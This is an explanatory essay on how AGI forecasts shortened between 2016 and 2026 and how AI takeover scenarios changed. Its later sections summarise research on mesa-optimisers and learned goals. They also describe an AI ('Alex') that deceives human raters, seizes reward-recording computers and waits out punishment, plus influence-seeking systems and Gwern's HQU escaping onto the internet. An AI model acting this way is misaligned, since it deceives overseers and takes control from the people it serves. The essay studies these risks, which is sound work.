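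Models have kept improving since then. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that progress stopped in 2025. Sutskever's complaint about generalisation could still be right, because a model might do well on such tasks after practising many similar ones, like the student with 10,000 hours of practice.

The essays of 2020 were right that scale was necessary, at least for the methods anyone had. DeepMind, which according to Gwern had planned to assemble AGI from separately invented parts, also turned to large language models. No smaller system built on different principles has matched them. Such a system may still be possible, since the human brain learns from far less text than they do.

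Developers never really tested whether predicting text would have been enough by itself. They added training on human ratings and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, because these made models more useful than further pretraining alone. The success of the combined systems so far cannot confirm the most extreme version of the hypothesis, which Gwern had not held. In the 2020 essay, Gwern described GPT-3 as "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI, and expected pretrained networks to supply the knowledge of the world that reinforcement learning lacked.

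Another version of the strong hypothesis is that developers need only scale up one architecture, which may already exist, though it leaves the training method open. Transformers have done well by that standard, although developers have modified them considerably. Reinforcement learning also takes a great deal of computation. Sutskever had heard that companies were by then using more computation for it than for pretraining, because a model may have to work through a very long attempt to learn a little from the result. He was not sure that this should count as scaling, since a company could get more from the same computers by finding a better way to train.

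## How much did forecasts of AGI shorten, and because of what?

Gwern thought it irresponsible to extrapolate from GPT-3 to a date for human-level AI, but other risk writers had for years been estimating when AGI would arrive. Most of their forecasts shortened between 2016 and 2026, some by decades. The reasons are harder to identify, because several writers changed their minds when no famous system had just appeared, and some gave reasons that had little to do with AlphaGo or GPT-3.

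The forecasts also cover different events. Some are about AGI and others are about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy took this to mean software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. An AI that automated scientific research and little else might be transformative without being AGI, so the two could arrive at different times.

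Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland have the longest record of AGI forecasts. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their past medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. Kokotajlo's first two medians are rough, because Lifland inferred them from probabilities Kokotajlo had entered on Metaculus, such as 30% by 2040. The group's newest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Christiano gave his forecasts in lectures in Toronto and in an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

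| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy | 2016 | Transformative AI | Over 10% by 2036 | Rapid progress in deep learning |
| Christiano | November 2016 | Broadly human-level AI, if prosaic AGI is possible | "Significant chance" within 10 to 20 years | Success of learning with a lot of computation and data |
| MIRI researchers | 2017 | AGI | More confident than before of AGI by 2035, but still a medium-to-high chance of none | AlphaGo and three other developments |
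| Kokotajlo | 2018 | AGI | Median about 2070 | None recorded |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2020 | AGI | Median about 2050 | None recorded |
| Cotra | September 2020 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2036, median 2050 | "Biological anchors" model |
| Kokotajlo | November 2020 | "Point of no return" | About 50% by 2030 | His own inputs to Cotra's model |
| Lifland | 2021 | Transformative AI | Median about 2060 | Suspected that AI risk writers were biased towards early dates |
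| Lifland | July 2022 | AGI | About 20% by 2036, median about 2050 | Fast progress on two tests |
| Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI | 35% by 2036, median about 2040 | AI need only automate AI research |
| Kokotajlo | December 2022 | AGI | Median 2027 | None recorded |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | AGI | Median about 2030 | Progress slower than in his group's "AI 2027" scenario |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | A study of faster progress at Anthropic |
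| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | The same study |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown | Events of the previous three to six months |

Kokotajlo's "point of no return" is the moment when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. It could come before or after AGI.

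### How the biological anchors worked

Cotra posted her report as a draft in September 2020. She wanted to know when a company would be able to afford to train a transformative AI, and she used the human brain to estimate how much computation the training would take. Her main calculation went roughly like this:

1. Estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to match the human brain.
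2. Assume that a transformative neural network would do about as many, which fixes its size.
3. Estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs. Cotra relied largely on the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, and had the number of examples grow as N^0.8, where N is the number of weights.
4. Multiply operations per second by seconds per example and by the number of examples, to get the computation for the whole training run.
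5. Project when a company could pay for it, given cheaper chips, more efficient algorithms and growing budgets.

Cotra called the seconds per example the "effective horizon length". It is about one second of reading for text prediction but might be hours or months for learning to run a research project, where each example therefore requires far more computation.

The table below applies the method to two horizons, using round numbers for illustration. The network does 10^16 operations a second and needs 20 trillion examples. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020. If better chips and better algorithms each halve the cost every two and a half years, together they halve it every 15 months.

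| | 30 seconds per example | 10,000 seconds (nearly 3 hours) per example |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for training | 6 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Cost in 2020 | $60 trillion | $20 quadrillion |
| Year the cost falls to $100 billion | About 2032 | About 2042 |

Cotra did this for horizons from seconds to years. She also considered very different anchors, such as the computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history. She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it and averaged the results. She assumed an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would be enough if someone trained a large enough network, without an astronomical amount of computation.

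Cotra's method assumes that a large network learns its abilities from data. If programmers wrote a seed AI by hand, its arrival would depend on their insights, and trends in chip prices can't predict when those will come. Moravec had forecast when a cheap computer could run as fast as a brain, while Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a network of that size, which takes vastly more computation than running it.

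### Why Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040

Cotra's original forecast gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, she raised these to 35% and 60%, and put her median at about 2040. She calculated that the change for 2036 tripled the odds, from about 0.18 (0.15/0.85) to about 0.54 (0.35/0.65). To justify that change, what she had learned since 2020 would have to be three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

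Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable AI would be enough. She had previously imagined an AI that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, including scientific research. She now thought AI only had to automate most of AI research, because the automated researchers could then build the rest. For example, if the field needed ten more years to produce an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times as fast would reduce that to one year.

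This also changed her view of the horizon. In 2020 she had thought a transformative AI would need to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does, and that training this ability would take examples lasting hours. By 2022 she had seen little sign that such training was getting easier. But an AI that writes code for machine-learning experiments might not need that ability, since people have already published an enormous amount of code and can score many experiments quickly. She therefore gave more weight to short horizons, including one of about a second, which amounts to enlarging a language model to roughly the size of a brain.

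Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Three corrections, by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, together raised her estimate nearly tenfold. And she had projected budgets and research as simple trends, without considering that profitable AI would attract more investment or that AI would speed up research.

Only a few of her reasons were about what AI systems had done since 2020. Deep learning had not "hit a wall", but she had expected that, so it shortened her forecast only modestly. Models had improved faster than forecasters predicted on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Two other developments pointed to a later date. Companies had made less money from language models than she expected, and Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a network of a given size should train on more data than she had assumed.

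A reader noticed that Cotra's new numbers implied a 3.75% chance of transformative AI in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% in each year of the 2040s. Cotra answered that spending on training was growing fast because it had started low. Companies that were already spending tens of billions of dollars on a model, and still had no transformative AI, would find it hard to keep increasing their budgets at that rate, she said. Her forecast therefore depended heavily on how long investors would keep funding that growth.

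### Which input was wrong?

In December 2021 Yudkowsky argued that the whole approach was invalid. He did not think that how much computation the brain uses could show how much an AI built differently would need, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. He later summarised his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", adding that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

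Karnofsky had already conceded much of this a few weeks earlier. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting rough limits on when transformative AI would arrive. This defence is reasonable if readers use the forecast that way, but they can easily mistake a median of 2050 for an expected date.

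Scott Alexander revisited the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and concluded that the method had worked surprisingly well apart from one number. Forecasters had multiplied the growth in physical computation by the growth in algorithmic efficiency to get the growth in "effective compute". Alexander cited a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and her colleague Tom Davidson with measurements by the research group Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

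Algorithms account for most of the gap. Cotra had expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch's figure was 3.0. Without these gains, physical computation grew about 2.8 times a year in the forecast and 3.6 times in reality, a much smaller error. If AGI needed a trillion times as much effective compute as an AI of 2020, reaching it would take 22 years at the forecast's total growth rate of 3.6 times a year, and less than 12 at the actual rate of 10.7 times.

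Cotra had taken her estimate mainly from one paper, which measured the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. That amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but cannot yet test their ideas on a transformative model. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Even the rate measured for AlexNet, about 1.7 times a year, would have been too low.

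Cotra's report warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Nostalgebraist quoted that warning in a critique, but he mainly objected that the forecast depended on chips continuing to get cheaper. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander thought Yudkowsky had been right that the forecast was too late but not, so far, about the reason. Yudkowsky had argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s to reach AGI, researchers would find something better first. Instead, deep learning produced results sooner, and Alexander saw no new paradigm as large as the one he understood Yudkowsky to have predicted.

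Alexander could check Cotra's growth rates against measurements, but AGI had not arrived, so he could check her date only against other people's forecasts. The corrected model's date of 2030 matched what most forecasters expected when he wrote, but they had seen the same trends, so their agreement is weak evidence that 2030 is correct.

### Did the forecast mislead funders?

Open Philanthropy paid for much of the early research on AI safety, so its beliefs about timelines affected people beyond its staff. In December 2025 Yudkowsky accused it of basing its grants on bad forecasts and promoting them over better ones. His main example was Cotra's report, which gave a median timeline of 30 years. He recalled staff telling him in person that views like hers would decide MIRI's chances of getting money. He compared the foundation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10%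 chance that it will go down within a week, just as others start looking for the lifeboats.

Yudkowsky asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funds before ChatGPT, and said in advance that tolerance of private disagreement would not count. People who knew the foundation from the inside disputed his account. One wrote that many staff had expected AGI within 30 years, and that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with short timelines and high risk, because staff thought they could do more good there. Another said that Davidson's model of a fast transition to superintelligence had existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and that reviews and revisions delayed its publication.

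Other replies compared Cotra's forecasts with the alternatives. She had projected training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. In 2022 a group of superforecasters expected the largest runs to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Yudkowsky's record was harder to judge because he had avoided official forecasts, but in 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. Christiano had given an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though both had thought it unlikely.

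Kokotajlo defended Cotra's model as something to build on. He recalled replacing each number in her spreadsheet with one he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, people were choosing inputs to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, although he agreed that they still played a central part.

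The argument about funding rests almost entirely on people's memories. A list of grants, with the timelines staff had in mind when they made each one, could settle much of it, but nobody in the exchange produced one. Yudkowsky's objection to the public message is easier to support, because a foundation can fund work on scenarios where AGI arrives early while its best-known report leads other people to think AGI is three decades away.

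### Which events moved the risk writers?

The clearest documentary evidence that a particular system shortened forecasts is for AlphaGo, because MIRI named it as a reason. But MIRI also named three other developments and did not say how much each had contributed. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast drew on recent progress in deep learning as a whole and on the possibility that a few general methods would work for a very wide variety of tasks.

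GPT-3's effect on forecasts is less certain than its reputation suggests. Cotra did most of her work between May 2019 and July 2020, so she had built much of her model before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Kokotajlo's median fell by about 20 years between early 2020 and November 2020, the largest quick change in the table. GPT-3 and Cotra's report both appeared in that period, and he attributes the change to her spreadsheet, though GPT-3 may well have affected the numbers he typed into it. GPT-3 clearly did affect Andy Jones, who dropped everything to work on AI safety.

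Other risk writers hardly changed their forecasts. In 2021 Karnofsky's median for transformative AI was about 2060, and he still gave it "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, the same figure he had published in 2016. Since "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 40%, his private estimate may have changed more than the published figure shows. Lifland held roughly the same view in 2021, a year after GPT-3.

Lifland's median forecast fell to 2050 in July 2022, after models did much better on MATH and MMLU than he or most other forecasters had expected. By January 2024 it was 2038, and he thought GPT-4 was probably one reason. Kokotajlo's median had already fallen to 2027 by December 2022, when he was working at OpenAI. Both later lengthened their forecasts a little. Kokotajlo shifted to 2028 in February 2025, partly because pretraining seemed to be slowing down and partly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic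 had persuaded him that AI would still lack important abilities after it scored well on benchmarks.

GPT-3 immediately had a strong effect on a few people's forecasts. More people changed their forecasts in 2022, when they could compare new results with predictions they had written down. The dates don't support the idea that AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 each took a similar number of years off everyone's forecast.

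### Did other AI researchers change their minds?

Surveys of ordinary AI researchers show whether the same events changed minds beyond risk writers, who follow AI progress unusually closely. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. This standard, which they called "high-level machine intelligence", is more demanding than AGI because it includes physical work.

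A separate group surveyed researchers in 2019 (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The group asked most respondents about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, which is an easier milestone.

| Survey dates | Recent events | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol | 2061 |
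| September 2019–March 2020 | AlphaGo Zero, GPT-2 | 2060 (easier milestone) |
| June–August 2022 | GPT-3 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 2047 |

The forecast date moved one year earlier in the six years up to 2022, and 13 years earlier in the fourteen months after that. Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the 2022 result as 2059, before a small correction. By its figures, the milestone was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022, but six years of that eight-year drop are just the time that passed between the two forecasts.

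These surveys can't show how AlphaGo affected forecasts, because even the earliest began two months after the Lee Sedol match. They can be used to test the effect of GPT-3, because the 2022 survey took place two years after its release and a few months before ChatGPT. In that survey, the average researcher's forecast for the most general milestone was almost the same as in 2016.

The 2019 survey is harder to use because Zhang and colleagues changed many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). But they also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey the original question again. The group's median moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance. Researchers nevertheless became much more optimistic about machine writing. They now expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, where the 2016 group had said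 2059. Zhang and colleagues suggested that transformers might explain this change.

In the 2023 survey, researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but their forecasts for specific tasks changed by only one year on average. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 tasks that appeared in both that survey and the previous one. Researchers moved 21 of them earlier and 11 later. The 13-year change therefore seems to reflect a shift in their general outlook more than in their views about particular tasks.

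Researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording. In 2023, people who chose a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the answer moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events should be nearly the same. This is a good reason not to trust any of the dates. The comparison over time is more reliable because Grace and colleagues kept the wording almost the same. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the 37 years from the combined 2022 survey.

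Adding four conferences and journals to the survey in 2023 apparently does not explain the change, since researchers from the original two conferences gave very similar answers. About 15% of the people contacted replied, and the survey found no sign of a large bias in who did.

The timing fits ChatGPT, but in those fourteen months OpenAI also released GPT-4, other companies released their own chatbots, and prominent scientists signed public letters about the dangers of AI. The surveys can't separate the effects of these events, but they do make it unlikely that GPT-3 alone had changed the minds of most AI researchers.

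### Who publishes a forecast?

The risk writers in the table chose to publish, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to do so. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is less likely to work on AI risk at all. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) raised this problem about an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, whose median forecast was 2040. The largest group among its 170 respondents was 72 people from a conference on AGI, where the response rate was 64%, compared with 31% overall.

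Selection bias may also exaggerate the trend, because people are more likely to write about their forecasts after shortening them than when they haven't changed. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, for example, describes how its author came to expect AGI around 2030.

Tracking the same people's forecasts over time helps, but those people influence one another. Lifland attributed part of a three-year drop in 2024 to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Cotra wrote that most of her social circle felt strongly that AGI was near, and that she constantly heard her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short. She knew that most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have called them too short, and worried that she was less curious about their objections than she should be.

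Some people with short timelines kept them private. One participant in the 2025 argument over Open Philanthropy remembered a private talk in 2018 by people close to the foundation, who took seriously the possibility that AGI would arrive early but wanted this kept confidential. They feared that others would hear only that AI was important and rush to build it. If many people kept quiet in this way, forecasts published before GPT-3 put AGI later than risk writers privately expected, and part of the apparent shift was a growing willingness to talk.

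### The forecasts of November 2026

The cause of the latest change is better documented than the causes of the earlier ones. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts several times during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Three months later, all three thought that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

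Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described the findings in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR combined many test results into a single score and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

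Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028.

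A forecaster should change their forecast a lot after seeing something they had thought so unlikely, provided the measurement is sound, but there are reasons to be careful about this one. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR concluded that growth in training computation could not explain the speed-up, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR also made clear that the 80% share was a guess. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and said their modelling might contain errors.

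Christiano told an audience in Toronto the same week that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported his figure for the coming year in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His 1-in-3 estimate in the table is higher because it is the chance that an AI would be able to overthrow the government, and an AI with that ability might not use it.

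Christiano gave a recent reason. Gibbs (2026) quoted him in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* as saying that the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming" to people following the field closely. Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September, so he may have known things the public did not.

Others also shortened their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to METR's report, including one from Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030. Many people remained sceptical.

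It is hard to tell how far Christiano himself has moved since 2016. The period he named that year began in November 2026, so his new forecast falls at the very start of it. He never said how large a "significant chance" was, so his old forecast could need almost no revision or a great deal.

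## How did the AI in takeover scenarios change?

As risk writers shortened their forecasts, they also changed the AI in their takeover scenarios, which are accounts of how AI systems might take control of the world from people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes one such scenario in four stages. First, programmers build a seed AI, which initially depends on them for most of its progress. It then becomes better than they are at designing AI and improves itself until it is superintelligent. Next, it plans in secret, pretending to cooperate while it looks for a way out of its confinement. Finally, it attacks, perhaps with weapons it has made unnoticed.

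Bostrom mostly didn't specify how the program worked. In many of his examples, a goal went wrong because programmers had chosen an instruction badly. An AI told to make people smile, for instance, might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) listed his book among early works that mainly assumed older kinds of machine learning or symbolic AI, in which a program follows written rules. That describes many of his examples well, but the four stages would work with almost any kind of AI, so later writers could keep much of the plot when they wrote about newer systems.

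*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described a loss of control spread across a whole economy. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) was an imagined history of the years 2022 to 2026. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022) was a short story, and *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) followed one company's AI from training to revolt. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) went through the near future almost month by month. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) told the story of an AI called Sable.

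| Scenario | What the AI is made of | How it gains ability | Where its goals come from | What it needs | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | A seed AI, details left open | Redesigns itself | Programmers specify them, often badly | Left open | A team of programmers |
| Christiano, 2019 | Many machine-learning systems | Training, and trial and error across the economy | Training can favour systems that seek influence | Wide use in business, government and armies | Many organisations |
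| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Huge transformers trained on text and images | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning on games | Rewards shape what it says, but nobody knows its real aims | Training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars | OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind |
| Gwern, 2022 | A network designed by evolutionary search | Practice on many tasks, then retraining at a larger scale | Reward, plus imitation of a fictional evil AI | A day on a company's chips, then a billion hacked devices | A researcher at "MoogleBook" |
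| Cotra, 2022 | One large network, "Alex" | Prediction, imitation, then reinforcement learning | Training on human ratings and other scores | Enormous computation and many human raters | One company, "Magma" |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A series of networks, up to "Agent-4" | Reinforcement learning, and research by AI copies | Whatever scored best in training | The largest data centres in the world | One leading company, "OpenBrain" |
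| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | One large network, "Sable" | Gradient descent, then a long run on many chips | A by-product of training | A very large cluster of chips | One company, "Galvanic" |

The contrast is sharpest for Yudkowsky, who in 2001 set out to design benevolence into an AI. In his 2025 story, engineers train Sable by gradient descent and do not know what goals it has acquired.

### Goals that nobody wrote

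A trained network may pursue a goal that appears nowhere in its programmers' code, so they may not be able to find a bad goal by rereading what they wrote. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which presented research that MIRI supported, explained how this could happen.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" begins by separating what a thing is for from what it is trying to do. A designer chose a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do so. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it contains. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. The network it produces usually isn't one, but planning helps with many tasks, so gradient descent might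 find a network that plans.

Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a "mesa-optimiser". Programmers choose the "base objective" that training uses to score the network. The network selects its plans by a "mesa-objective", which is whatever objective happened to produce good results during training, not one the programmers chose.

Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things will therefore score equally well in training. Gradient descent works from the score, so it doesn't favour the agent that looks for doors. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, the agent that looks for doors will go to the door, while the other will go just as skilfully to the red object.

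An agent that had learned nothing would only wander. The agent that seeks red things can plan well, so a more capable version would be better at reaching the wrong place. Training it in mazes with blue doors would correct this, while more practice in the same mazes would not, but the trainers would have to realise beforehand that colour was a problem.

Hubinger and colleagues called this a failure of inner alignment, because the network's own objective differs from the one used in training. Outer alignment fails when the training objective differs from what people want, as with Bostrom's instruction to make people smile. If training produces mesa-optimisers, developers have to avoid both failures.

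The paper also compares training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced brains that care about other things, and some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offered this as an illustration and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. They also admitted that it was very poorly understood when training produces optimisers.

By 2022 an experiment had shown that a network can competently pursue the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues described a game in which an agent earned rewards for collecting keys and opening boxes with them. The training levels had more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. The game was small and the mistake harmless, and the result is weak evidence that a large language model would have one goal that it pursues everywhere.

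Ngo and colleagues also loosened the definition of a goal. On their account, a network has a goal if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which actions lead to them, and consistently picks actions that lead to the outcomes it favours. It does not need a separate, identifiable search procedure. They cited work showing that AlphaZero had learned human chess concepts, such as the safety of the king, that nobody had programmed in. Representing the king's safety is only one part of having a goal, and they considered it an open question how far existing networks had goals.

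### From a wrong goal to a takeover

To plot a takeover, an AI must pursue a goal, as an agent that seeks red objects does, and also understand that people are training it and can change or delete it. Cotra called this understanding "situational awareness" and described how a company might produce it with methods that already existed.

Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate a person working at a computer. It then uses reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, including games, software and business advice, with scores that come partly from human raters and partly from automatic measures. Alex learns a great deal about the raters, because knowing what they like and what they fail to notice helps it score well. Alex scores highest by doing good work and appearing safe, while deceiving the raters when they will not find out.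 Cotra called this "playing the training game".

Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on science and technology. People understand less and less of what the copies are doing, and at some point Alex could get more by taking control than by pleasing its raters. Cotra argued that this holds whether Alex wants reward or something else. If it wants reward, it can seize the computers that record its reward and keep the recorded reward high. If it has another aim, control gives it the freedom and resources to pursue that aim. Magma could punish a failed attempt, but the punishment might only teach Alex to wait for a better chance.

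Cotra concluded that a takeover was more likely than not if companies raced to build the most powerful models they could, this kind of training was enough to automate scientific research, and developers took only basic and obvious precautions. She did not claim that all three conditions were true. She also thought the exact story she told was very unlikely, because she expected slower progress and more specialised models. So her argument explains why ordinary safety testing might miss the problem, but it does not give an overall probability of a takeover.

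Christiano had made a related argument that did not depend on a single malicious AI. Training tries out a vast number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would score well too, since doing what the trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. This worried him because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while only a narrow range of goals match what the trainers intend. But gradient descent changes a network gradually, so it might produce well-behaved systems before any were sophisticated enough to seek influence this way. Christiano did not know which effect would be stronger, but found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

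Christiano rejected the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers humanity. In his version, people hand over more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured goals. Automated police, for example, might lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. Some systems also seek influence, and they behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes several systems fail at once, the failures spread, and people cannot regain control. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano imagined 100 billion AI workers and said it would be too late to undo the arrangement, because almost every worker in the world would oppose the change.

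Two replies questioned how much Christiano's scenario differed from the older picture. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI risk, thought the older picture was still quite plausible if there was a large hardware overhang when developers found the last missing piece. The researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording had misled readers into thinking the scenario involved no robot armies. A *Vox* journalist had described one half of it as human irrelevance. Shulman replied that every effective army would be automated by then, so the AI systems could take control by force. Christiano had changed how the AI gets into a position to take control much more than what it could do afterwards.

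### What the stories took from AlphaGo and GPT-3

In his essay, Christiano mentioned neither AlphaGo nor OpenAI's language models, and wrote that his concern "doesn't rest on a detailed story about modern ML training". The essay continued his 2016 argument about prosaic AGI. Later scenarios were much more specific about where the AI came from.

In Kokotajlo's story, the account of 2022 begins "GPT-3 is finally obsolete". Companies build transformers about as large as GPT-3 but train them on images and video as well as text. These models make entertaining chatbots but are bad at working towards a goal. By 2026, companies have built assistants that combine the models' general knowledge with "the agentyness of traditional game-playing AIs". The assistants join the line of research that led to GPT-3 with the one that included AlphaGo. Kokotajlo took his estimates of falling computing costs largely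 from Cotra's 2020 report.

Cotra gave a reason for combining prediction with reinforcement learning. She thought game-playing systems such as AlphaStar, which DeepMind built for the video game StarCraft, had arguably memorised a large number of moves and tactics, whereas GPT-3 and PaLM could respond fairly sensibly to instructions they had never seen. Like Gwern in the scaling-hypothesis essay, she attributed this to varied training text and the high accuracy required in training. In Cotra's story, prediction gives Alex its broad understanding, and reinforcement learning teaches it to make plans.

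Gwern wanted to show that foom was possible "using solely known sorts of NN & scaling effects" (NN means neural network). In his story, a researcher starts a routine experiment on a system called HQU and goes out for the evening. The narrator says this is normal, because AlphaZero learned to play Go better than any human in less than a day. HQU invents better network designs, practises thousands of tasks, and learns to plan somewhat like MuZero, AlphaZero's successor.

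HQU's goals come partly from its reading. It finds an old web page about Clippy, an AI that turns against people in order to make paperclips, and notices that Clippy's situation resembles its own. It gives the idea "I am Clippy" a probability of about 0.001%. It also calculates that Clippy, after seizing the computers, could set its own reward as high as it liked. Suppose ordinary work earns 100 points and a takeover would earn a billion. A 0.001% chance of a billion points is worth 10,000 points, so the idea affects HQU's choices even though it is almost certainly false. HQU starts to do what Clippy would do, sees itself doing so, and takes this as evidence that it is Clippy.

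This is a cleverer use of GPT-3 than giving the AI a bigger network. A text predictor learns to imitate the writers of its training text, which includes stories about AI takeovers. But the plot also depends on a lot of luck. HQU is about a hundredth the size of the largest model of its time, nobody is watching the experiment, and it has live access to the internet. The story is more convincing about how known methods might combine than about how likely they are to do so.

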